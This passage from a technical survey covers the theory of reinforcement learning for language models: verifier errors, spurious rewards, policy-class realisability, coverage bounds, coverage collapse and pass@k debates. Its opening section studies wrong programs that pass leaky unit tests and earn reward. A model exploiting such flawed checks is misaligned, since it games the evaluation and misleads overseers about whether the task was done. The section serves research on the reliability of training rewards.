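Real verifiers make different errors depending on how they work. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J = 0.90. A language model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives J = 0.50. Unit tests also tend to accept too many wrong answers.

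Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of such natural false positives and fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The two groups were otherwise the same, and each run lasted 400 steps.

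The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points more accurate on held-out tasks than models trained with the original ones. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points. Training raised held-out MBPP accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so the improvement that bad rewards could have reduced was small.

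Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded responses that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. About 48% contained wrong code. The others failed for reasons such as time limits, invalid test inputs or tests that rejected correct programs. A stricter verifier can therefore reduce false positives but add false negatives.

The share of false positives among rewarded responses in training was predictable from the starting model. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from that model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the stricter ones. The two shares had a rank correlation of 0.80. During training, the share of false positives stayed flat in two of three model families and fell slightly in the third. It also didn't grow in two further sets of runs that were twice as long.

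If errors are random and J is positive, wrong responses should gradually disappear, including the ones that earn rewards. The flat share fits the toy example with aa better, because a wrong program that always passes earns as much as a correct one and the reward does not favour either. The result probably differs from the "python" experiment because each wrong program fits only one task, while in that experiment a single word earned a reward on every prompt. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

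Gupta and Joshi reach a similar view from their review of the literature: the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. Their evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

If the reward is a coin flip, J is 0 and the expected gradient is zero. Yet Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes two other rewards from these experiments. One is an inverted reward, which rewards only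 wrong answers, so J is −1. The other gives reward for matching a wrong answer that most of the model's own responses had given.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to ratio clipping. In a common version of clipping, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token with probability 0.05 reaches this limit at 0.06, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, since the limit would be 1.08. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already prefers. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of code, which happens to work well on these problems.

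A rival explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark during its earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the improvement to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

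*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges both accounts. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's choices less varied and is too weak to act as a learning signal. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and on training data that its researchers believe was not contaminated. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

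The theory's prediction for J = 0 did hold in the Python experiment of Rad and colleagues, which used clipping and where accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The model's earlier training seems to matter a great deal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text, with Llama models trained to follow general instructions. After further training on mathematical text, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much more like Qwen.

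## Which policies the theory allows

The formula for the regularised optimum π* is derived by optimising over all possible distributions of responses. A network can produce only the distributions that its parameters can express, which form its policy class. If π* lies outside this class, training cannot reach it, even with perfect rewards. Most theorems therefore assume realisability, meaning that the class contains π*, and use a class simple enough to analyse.

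### Four kinds of policy class

The most flexible class has one parameter for every response to every prompt:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ exp(θ_{x,y})

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled to sum to 1. Policies of this form make up the tabular softmax class. The class can represent any distribution that gives every response some probability, so it always contains π*. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* to study difficulties that do not come from sharing parameters between responses. But because responses share no parameters, these policies cannot generalise. Raising the parameter for one proof does not raise the probability of the same proof with a comma moved, or of any response to another prompt.

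A linear softmax over whole responses replaces the table with d numerical features φ(x, y) of the prompt and response:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β)

⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by the parameters. The formula is the one for π* with this sum in place of the reward, so the class contains π* if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Foster and colleagues prove a converse, that if the class contains π*, the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. The probabilities of responses with similar features now rise and fall together, but training cannot change the features.

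A linear softmax over next tokens applies the same idea at each prefix s:

π_θ(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩/β)

This corresponds to a standard language model in which only the last layer is trainable. Foster and colleagues allow different parameters at each position. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) uses one parameter vector for all positions and leaves out π_ref. It also assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response, and that some parameter vector of length 1 scores each correct token at least γ above every alternative whenever all earlier tokens are correct. Multiplying that vector by a large constant then makes the model almost always right. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, responses of 1,000 tokens and γ = 0.1, a factor of 230 gives about 99% accuracy. Most mathematics and programming tasks don't fit the assumption of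 a single correct response, because many differently worded answers deserve full marks.

Xie and colleagues, who introduced XPO, allow the policy class Π to be any finite set of policies that contains π*, and their guarantee depends on log|Π|, the logarithm of the set's size. Real networks fit this description because a model with N parameters stored as 32-bit numbers can represent at most 2^(32N) policies. For eight billion parameters, however, log|Π| could be as large as 180 billion. A sample count proportional to that number would far exceed the 30,000 or so prompts that the Tülu 3 developers used. This measure of complexity is therefore far too crude to explain why real networks learn from so little data.

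### Limits on the log-ratio

Xie and colleagues add a common technical condition. For every policy in the class and every response,

|log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))| ≤ V_max/β

The optimum π* always satisfies this condition with V_max equal to the range of the rewards. The condition excludes deterministic policies. For example, a policy that always answers ba in the two-token toy problem violates it for every V_max, because the logarithm is infinite for the other three responses.

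The limit applies to the log-ratio of a whole response, so small changes at each token add up. With β = 0.005 and V_max = 1, the limit is 200. If a model makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1.3 times as likely as the reference model does, the response's log-ratio is 262. A larger V_max would allow this model and weaken the guarantee only polynomially. But the condition alone guarantees very little about coverage, since a policy can still make a response exp(200) times as likely as the reference model does.

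### One parameter on the response, or one on the token

The response-level and token-level classes look alike, but the first normalises over whole responses and the second over the next token at each step. In the toy problem with exp(1/β) = 3, the verifier accepts only ba, and the regularised optimum gives ba a probability of 0.5. With θ = 1 and a single feature that is 1 for ba and 0 for the other responses, the response-level policy triples the weight of ba and rescales, which reproduces the optimum exactly.

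If the parameter instead applies to the completing token, the feature is 1 for choosing a after b and 0 for every other choice. With θ = 1, the model picks a after b with probability 3/4. The parameter doesn't affect the first token, so the model still picks b half the time, and ba has probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

| Response | Reference model | Response-level parameter | Token-level parameter |
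|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| ab | 0.40 | 0.267 | 0.400 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.125 |

The response-level parameter takes probability from all three wrong answers, while the token-level parameter takes it only from bb. Within this token-level class, θ = 1 also maximizes J, the reward minus the penalty, at 0.315, compared with 0.369 for the overall optimum. A larger θ would raise the accuracy but lower J, and the accuracy would still never exceed 0.5.

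Foster and colleagues use a similar two-token example to prove that the gap can be much wider. The first-token features do not distinguish the two possible first tokens, so no token-level policy produces the best response more than half the time, while the regularised optimum can produce it with probability at least 0.99. The reward in their example is a weighted sum of the token features, so a linear reward does not guarantee that the token-level class contains π*.

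### Features that predict success

Adding a feature that distinguishes b from a at the first token fixes the toy class. The feature's weight must double the odds of choosing b, so it must be β log 2, or about 0.63. This weight equals V* after b, the regularised value of that prefix.

More generally, Foster and colleagues show that the token-level class contains π* exactly when, at every prefix, the differences between tokens in the optimal regularised Q-function are weighted sums of the differences in their features. The Q-function includes the value of everything that follows, so the features must contain information about how the response is likely to end.

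What they must predict also depends on the penalty. With a 0/1 reward, suppose the reference model would finish correctly from prefix s with probability p. Then

V*(s) = β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β))

When β is 10, this is close to p, so the success probability is a suitable feature. When β is 0.005, it is almost exactly 1 + β log p for any prefix with a realistic chance of success, so the features need to represent log p. Features that make π* realisable at one penalty strength can therefore fail to do so at another. The response-level class avoids this problem because a reward that is linear in the features gives the same θ for every β.

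Policies in the response-level class can be hard to use in practice because they may have no explicit token-by-token form. To find the probability of the next token, a program may have to add up the weights of every possible ending. With 20 binary tokens left, there are about a million endings.

Foster and colleagues' main algorithm avoids this sum by sampling complete responses from the reference model and rejecting some of them. In the toy problem, a program could accept ba every time and any other response a third of the time. Half of the samples would be accepted, and half of those would be ba. The trained policy is the reference model combined with this sampling procedure, and the model's weights do not change.

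### Small reward classes and small policy classes

A theorist can limit the candidate reward functions instead of the policies. Joshi and colleagues compare the two assumptions for a learner that sees examples of good answers but no scores. One is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class Π. The other is that the true reward belongs to a small class R, with the demonstrator free to choose among good answers in any way.

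When the demonstrator always gives an optimal answer, assuming a small reward class is provably strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class. Each policy in Π defines an artificial reward that is 1 for every answer the policy might give and 0 for all others, so there are at most |Π| of these rewards. A learner that scores at least 1 − ε under the demonstrator's artificial reward gives one of the demonstrator's possible answers with probability at least 1 − ε. Those answers are all optimal, so the learner is also within ε of the best true reward. Any method that works for small reward classes therefore works for small policy classes too.

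The reverse does not hold because a single reward function can have a huge number of optimal policies. If each of 100 prompts has ten correct answers, a demonstrator could choose with equal probability from any non-empty subset of each prompt's correct answers, which already gives about 10³⁰¹ optimal policies.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way of training on demonstrations, can fail in this setting even with only two candidate rewards. Suppose the true reward accepts 101 answers to a prompt and a rival accepts 100, with one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives the shared answer. If the learner considers only policies that choose evenly among the answers a reward accepts, maximum likelihood selects the rival's policy, because it gives the shared answer a probability of 1/100 rather than 1/101. The learner then answers correctly 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees.

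Joshi and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate reward and gives the answer with the largest total weight from candidates that score it as correct. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, it discards every candidate that scores that answer as incorrect. Among the remaining candidates, it doubles the weight of those that score the algorithm's answer as incorrect. The total weight never rises, while the true reward's weight doubles with every mistake, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is nine mistakes. The guarantee does not cover computing time, and finding the answer with the largest total weight requires searching over all possible responses.

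A KL penalty removes much of this asymmetry, because rewards and optimal policies then determine each other, up to a constant in the reward for each prompt. Xie and colleagues note that assuming Π contains π* is therefore equivalent to assuming a form of reward realisability.

Even so, one description can be simpler than the other. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) considers a reward that depends on only k of d features. A separate reward model can use this sparsity, and its error after n comparisons is of order (k log d)/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because training distorts the simple structure of the reward. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, the two numerators are about 92 and 10,000.

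### When the class leaves out the target

A learner is misspecified when its policy class does not contain the target. It can then do no better than the closest policy in the class, so the result depends on how "closest" is defined.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, study this for next-token training on n example sequences of length H. The learner picks the policy that makes the examples most probable. They measure the KL divergence from the true distribution of whole sequences to the learned one, and prove a bound with two terms, leaving out constants:

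best divergence in the class + H G log(|Π₀|/δ)/n

Here Π₀ is the set of next-token models, the same model predicts every position, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. G is an upper bound on how much any token's log-probability under the true distribution can exceed its log-probability under a model in the class. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

The multiplier on the first term does not grow with H. Rohatgi and colleagues had earlier used the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all sequences, and found that computationally efficient learners can have an error about H times the best in the class. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of measure, because KL divergences add up exactly over tokens and squared Hellinger distances do not. The drawback of KL is that the term that depends on n must grow with H, which is not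 necessary for shared models under Hellinger distance.

Even with a constant multiplier, the error can grow with the length of the answer. If the best available model has a divergence of 0.001 per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 1. For a reward between 0 and 1, a standard inequality then allows a loss of up to about 0.7. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 with the same inequality requires a total divergence below 0.02, or 0.00002 per token. The theorem also assumes the learner has examples from the target distribution, which a learner that sees only rewards does not have.

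In preference training, misspecification can reverse the direction of learning. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the derivation of the DPO loss assumes a tabular policy class, which has a separate parameter for each pair of prompt and answer. With fewer parameters, DPO finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons, out of the reward functions that the policy class can express. This fit gives more weight to pairs of answers that judges compare more often.

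In their example, answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the starting model gives them equal probability. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ because A usually wins, which makes B, the best answer, less likely. Gopalan and colleagues prove the reversal for large β, but it also happens at β = 1.

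| Training at β = 1, with unlimited comparisons | θ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.43 | 2.17 |
| Correct reward model, then best J in the class | −0.99 | 2.42 |

The judges in this example follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and supply unlimited data, so label noise does not affect the result. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable terms to the loss to account for the part of the reward that the policy class cannot express. AuxDPO aligned language models with held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

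According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, whether training with a separate reward model works better than DPO depends on which model class is too small. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class is too small, training on the fitted reward does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward class is too small, DPO can still find the optimum, while training on the fitted reward may not. If both are too small, either method can do better.

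### Frozen features and full networks

Huang and colleagues describe linear softmax policies as a model of learning with frozen pretrained features. Developers usually train far more than the last layer, so the question is how closely a full network behaves like one with fixed features. Near the reference model, any smooth network satisfies

log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) ≈ ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇log π_ref(y | x)⟩

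where θ₀ is the reference model's parameter vector and the gradient is taken there. The gradient acts as a fixed list of features of the whole response, which makes the network approximately a response-level linear softmax. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence, from Malladi and colleagues (2023), that fine-tuning often stays in this regime.

Gopalan and colleagues rely on the same approximation and show that it is accurate when β is large. The token-level toy policy shows how it fails when β is small. At exp(1/β) = 3 and θ = 1, the approximation gives a log-ratio of 0.55 for ba, while the true value is 0.41. At β = 0.005, the approximation gives 100, but the true value is 0.69 because the probability of ba cannot rise above 0.5. Many developers use a tiny penalty or none, so theorems that depend on the policy staying close to the reference model may not describe their training runs.

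Frozen features can also make learning look harder than it is. If the features do not distinguish a from b as a first token, last-layer training cannot make the toy model prefer b. A full network can learn the distinction by changing its internal features, but then the convenient mathematics of linear classes no longer applies.

Token-level linear models are less limited when they can write down intermediate results. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) cites a proof by Malach (2024) that they can learn any efficiently computable function from examples with suitable intermediate steps. For instance, no linear rule can compute whether two bits u and v differ. But a linear rule can compute a third bit w that is 1 only when u and v are both 1. Once the model has written w, the linear expression u + v − 2w is 1 when u and v differ and 0 otherwise.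 The proof requires training examples that show such steps, which a final reward does not supply.

A proof that no efficient method exists for linear softmax policies also rules out an efficient method for every kind of network, since such a method would have to work for linear softmax policies too. It does not show that any particular transformer is hard to train. Positive results for linear policies do not automatically extend to larger classes, because their proofs use the linear formula. Foster and colleagues expect their positive results to extend to policy classes of bounded eluder dimension, but say that it is less clear how to handle transformers.

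## How the starting model limits learning from final rewards

Training may never reach the ideal policy, even if the policy class contains it. A final score can reinforce a good response only if the learner produces it, and the base model determines how often that happens at the start of training.

### No signal without a correct response

With a 0/1 verifier and no baseline, every term of the REINFORCE gradient is 0 when all the responses in a batch are wrong, so the parameters don't change. GRPO has the same limitation, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes, because it compares each score with the group's average, and every score equals that average when all the responses fail. A baseline carried over from other prompts does produce an update, but that update only makes the sampled wrong responses less likely, without indicating a right one. If the model answers correctly with probability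 0.001, all 16 responses in a group are wrong 98.4% of the time.

Huang and colleagues measure how readily a policy finds the best responses by its response coverage:

C(π) = E[ 1/π(𝒴*_x | x) ]

Here 𝒴*_x is the set of responses to prompt x with the highest reward, and the average is over prompts. For one prompt, 1/π(𝒴*_x | x) is the average number of samples needed to get an optimal response. This number is 4 for the starting model in the two-token toy problem. Smaller values are better. Hard prompts dominate the average. For example, if a model succeeds with probability 1/2 on half the prompts and 1/1,000 on the rest, its response coverage is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501.

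Response coverage also determines how well best-of-N sampling works. This method involves no training. A program draws N responses from the base model, scores them all and returns the best. If each response is optimal with probability p, all N miss with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most 1/(Np). Averaging over prompts gives

P(best-of-N misses) ≤ C(π_base)/N

For the model with a coverage of 501, a thousand samples per prompt give a bound of 50% on the failure rate, while the true rate is about 18%. Best-of-N has to generate and score N responses for every new question, whereas training is meant to achieve the same quality with a single response. Three sets of theorems give different answers about whether the resources training needs also depend only moderately on the base model's coverage.

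### Few scores but many samples

Foster and colleagues separately count how many responses the learner draws from a model and how many it gets scored. Scoring may require an expert or a slow proof checker, while drawing a response takes only computing time.

They use the KL-regularised contextual bandit with a linear softmax over whole responses, and assume that this class contains the regularised optimum π*. Their measure of coverage applies the trajectory concentrability from offline learning to the optimum and the reference model:

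C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

This ratio is at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. With a 0/1 reward and a very weak penalty, it is close to 1/p, where p is the lowest success probability on any prompt, so it is a worst-case counterpart of response coverage.

The number of scores does not have to depend on C_cov. XPO's bound of order d²/ε² scores, for d features and a shortfall of ε, holds however poor the coverage. The number of samples does depend on it. For rewards with a range of 1, Foster and colleagues prove that a learner must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or, in the worst case, draw at least on the order of

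min{ C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2) }

responses, where C is the largest value of C_cov that the problem allows. With β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and a large C, that is about 22,000.

This bound comes from a hard problem with one prompt and one hidden good response, which the base model rarely gives. The learner can discover a response's features only by drawing it. The learner may draw from any policy in the class, but the good response stays rare unless the policy's parameters point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can therefore either guess directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or keep drawing from the base model until the good response appears.

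### How SpannerSampling saves scores

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses few scores and draws a number of samples polynomial in C_cov. It relies on two responses with the same features having the same reward in a linear model. Suppose the toy learner knows that the reward depends on one feature, which is 1 for ba and 0 for the other responses. It draws pairs from the starting model and ignores any pair whose features match, because it would learn nothing from scoring that pair. On average, it needs to draw between two and three pairs to find one containing ba and another response. It then learns all it needs to know about the reward by scoring that single pair.

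The algorithm keeps the feature differences of all the pairs it has scored and obtains new scores only when a pair differs in a direction they cover poorly. The scored pairs form the "spanner" in its name, and their number stays polynomial in the number of features, d, no matter how many pairs the algorithm draws.

In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a linear reward to the scores by least squares, inserts it into the formula for π*, and draws from the resulting policy with the rejection sampling described earlier. It scores each accepted response and one drawn directly from the reference model, then adds both to the data for the next fit. An inaccurate fit could assign a huge reward to responses that the reference model almost never produces, which would make rejection sampling very slow. The algorithm therefore ignores the fitted reward wherever the spanner covers a response's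 features poorly.

For rewards with a range of 1 and up to logarithmic factors, the costs are

scores: d²/(β × min{ε, β})

samples: (C_cov/β²) × (number of scores)²

The trained policy also needs about C_cov draws from the reference model for each answer it gives.

Changing the training loss cannot replace this extra sampling. Foster and colleagues call exploration "proper" if every scored response comes from a policy in the class, as it does when the algorithm chooses each round's policy by minimising a loss over that class. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that no proper algorithm can both use polynomially many scores and run in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). The proof encodes a hard logic problem in the features, so that almost every policy in the class keeps giving a useless response unless its parameters nearly solve the problem. Under the same conjecture,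 XPO's optimisation step has no efficient implementation for this class.

### Restarting from a prefix

Sequence-level coverage can be very poor even when every token is reasonably likely, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Foster and colleagues show that a learner can replace this product with its largest factor:

C_cond = max over prefixes s and tokens a of π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)

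In the toy problem with exp(1/β) = 3, C_cov is 2 and C_cond is 1.5, the ratio for choosing a after b.

The algorithm works backwards from the last token. It stores informative prefixes, returns to them, and tries different continuations, but receives scores only for complete responses. It needs polynomially many scores and samples, with C_cond in place of C_cov. Foster and colleagues regard the algorithm as a proof of concept because the polynomials are large. A step can be a single token or a longer passage, such as a lemma in a proof.

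The guarantee requires the token-level linear class to contain π*, so it does not apply to the combination lock. In the lock, C_cond is at most 2 if the reference model enters digits at random, but a useful feature would have to indicate whether the earlier digits were right, which the learner doesn't know.

### When each prompt has one correct answer

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a reward that gives much less information. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens, and any other response scores 0. The policy is the token-level linear softmax described earlier, with a margin of γ between each correct token and its alternatives.

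Their learner updates only on success, moving its parameters along the gradient of the correct response's log-probability. This is the same update as supervised training on that response, so the reward serves only to find the training example. Consider the prompts for which the sampling policy gives the correct answer with probability at least α throughout training. If these make up most of the prompts, an average error of ε on them takes about

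1/(α γ² ε)

prompts, with one response sampled per prompt and up to logarithmic factors. The learning rate has to shrink when the gradient is large. With a constant rate, the bound has an additional factor of H.

Sampling several responses per prompt requires far fewer scores. The learner first tries its current policy and, only if that fails, draws repeatedly from a mixture of the base model and random tokens. Under the margin assumption, a learner that always finds the correct answer eventually makes only about 1/γ² mistakes, so it rarely needs the repeated draws. The total number of scores falls to about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ², which is 20,000 instead of a million when γ = 0.1 and α = ε = 0.01.

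To extend this to all prompts, they define the likelihood quantile. For a base model q,

Q_q(ε) = the largest α such that q gives the correct answer with probability at most α on no more than a fraction ε of prompts

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.5 on 90% of prompts, 0.01 on 8%, and 10⁻¹² on the remaining 2%. The quantile Q_q(ε) is 0.01 at ε = 0.05, because a learner with a 5% error allowance can give up on the hardest 2%. At ε = 0.01 it is 10⁻¹². The number of scores needed is about (1/Q_q(ε) + 1/ε)/γ², so reducing the error from 5% to 1% lengthens the search from about a hundred samples to about a trillion. Response coverage counts every prompt, including the hardest 2%, so its value for this model is about 20 billion.

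### The barrier and how process rewards avoid it

A good base model trained on n labelled examples has an error of about 1/(γ²n) in this setting. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for any pre-training method, there are tasks on which the likelihood quantile at any clearly smaller error is at most A^(−H), the success rate of choosing every token at random. They also prove that learners in such settings need a search of order 1/Q_q(ε). In the worst case, a learner using outcome rewards therefore needs exponentially many scores to reduce the error much below that of the base model. For example, if a prompt shares no features with earlier prompts, what the learner knows about the earlier ones cannot guide its search.

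The learner still needs exponentially many scores even if they come from a learned reward model. Jia and colleagues showed earlier that the data needed to fit such a model from total rewards can be polynomial in the number of steps. The fitted model can identify the correct response, but only once the learner has generated it.

A process reward that checks each prefix avoids the exponential search. The learner tries tokens until one passes, keeps it and moves to the next position. With random guesses, this takes on the order of A × H checks instead of A^H. A good base model reduces the factor A. The relevant measure is then a token-level likelihood quantile, based on the correct token to which the model gives the lowest probability. This relies on the strong assumption that the checker can correctly determine at every position whether the response still matches the only correct answer.

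Their synthetic experiment shows the barrier. Responses had 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and prompts fell into 32 clusters. After supervised training, the base model gave the correct response with probability below 10⁻¹² at four of the cluster centres. Training then ran for 4,000 steps with 1,024 samples per step, too few to expect even one correct response at those centres. With outcome rewards, the probabilities there stayed at practically zero and the test error levelled off. With process rewards, the probabilities rose and the error kept falling. The clusters lie around different coordinate axes, so one cluster's prompts give little information about another's, which makes the barrier harder to avoid than it would be with related tasks.

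They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The post-trained model had the larger likelihood quantile except at small ε, where both estimates were zero. Each estimate used 64 responses per problem, too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from a rate of one in a thousand.

### When reward rises but the best answer disappears

A base model with good coverage does not guarantee fast training either. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can lose that coverage, even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. For any ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model with a response coverage of at most 6. Before the policy settles within ε of the maximum reward, its response coverage grows to the order of exp(c/√ε) for some constant c. The number of gradient steps is at least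 of order

(worst coverage during training)/(learning rate × √ε)

They call this coverage collapse. It happens with any KL penalty towards the base model, or with none.

A small example shows how reward can rise while the best answer becomes rarer. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, and a decent one has reward 0.95 and probability 1/2. A million wrong responses with reward 0 share the remaining third. In this policy class, exact REINFORCE changes the logit of each response y at the rate

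π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

The average reward is initially 0.64, so the rate is 0.060 for the best response and 0.154 for the decent one, which is higher only because the decent response is more common. As its probability grows, the probability of every other response falls, including the best one. Each wrong response is so rare that its logit barely changes, but together the wrong responses keep the average reward just below 0.95, so the decent response's probability keeps growing.

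With small steps, the probability of the best response eventually falls to about 2 in 100 million, while the average reward rises steadily towards 0.95. The best response still has an above-average reward, so its logit grows, but each increase is proportional to the response's probability. At a learning rate of 0.2, the logit rises by less than a billionth per step, so recovery takes billions of steps. Best-of-N sampling from the original model would find the best response after six samples on average.

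The problem comes from the path that gradient ascent takes, not from the regularised optimum, which at β = 0.005 gives the best response a probability of 99.99% in this example. β must be of order ε or smaller to allow a policy within ε of the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak does little to stop a response's probability from falling during training. At β = 0.005, a hundredfold fall in a response's probability adds only 0.023 to its effective reward.

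With a single prompt and a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is the probability of a correct response, so one cannot rise while the other falls. The single-prompt theorem therefore applies to graded rewards, such as those from reward models, partial credit or length penalties. With many prompts and shared parameters, average accuracy can still rise while accuracy on some prompts falls.

### Resetting the reference model

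Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. Each round solves an easy problem close to the current policy, and the improvements accumulate. If every round finds its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) exp(t r(x, y)/β)

and its expected reward is within (β/t) × log C(π_base) of the maximum. In the toy problem with exp(1/β) = 3, each round triples the odds of ba, so its probability goes from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.96.

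A hundred rounds at β = 1 have the same final target as one round at β = 0.01, but reaching it gradually is safer. If each round is solved exactly, the probability of an optimal response never falls. The strong penalty also keeps each policy close to the previous one, so useful responses stay common enough to produce a gradient.

Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, the final policy has nearly the same guarantee, and that on most prompts every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does. A simplified PPO with linear features of whole responses takes on the order of C(π_base)/ε³ gradient steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the features.

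Some developers already reset the reference model during training. The recipes for DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL replace it periodically, and those for Kimi K1.5 and K2 measure each update against the current policy. Other successful recipes, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have no KL penalty and rely on clipping. Huang and colleagues leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

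The theorems seem to disagree about whether a poor base model makes scores expensive, but they assume different rewards and count different costs.

| Result | Reward | Cost | Dependence on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Linear in d features of the response | Scores | None through coverage |
| Foster and colleagues | Linear in d features of the response | Samples | Polynomial in C_cov for SpannerSampling |
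| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | 1 for one correct response, otherwise 0 | Scores | About 1/Q_q(ε) |
| Huang and colleagues | Graded | Gradient steps of REINFORCE | Possibly exponential even with good coverage |

In Foster and colleagues' model, the scores of poor responses help predict the scores of good ones, whereas a wrong response in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model reveals only that it is wrong. Without knowing the answers in advance, expressing this second reward as a linear function of response features could require about as many features as there are responses. A bound polynomial in the number of features, d, would then be exponential in the response length, H.

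Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's positive result is also compatible with coverage collapse, because it covers prompts on which the sampling policy keeps giving the correct answer with probability at least α throughout training. Continuing to sample from the base model ensures this, but sampling only from the current policy does not, and coverage collapse is one way the condition can fail.

### Does training only sharpen the base model?

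Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect verifier. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the central finding in this dispute, from Yue and colleagues (2025). Reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the base models solved more problems than the trained ones when both had many attempts.

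Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the two models scored about the same, with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the improvement from training.

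These results suggest that training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, but they do not exactly match the regularised optimum. For a 0/1 reward, the optimum raises the probability of success on every prompt the base model can solve at all, so it cannot lower pass@k at any k. When pass@k falls on new problems, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as loss of coverage during training or interference between prompts that share parameters.

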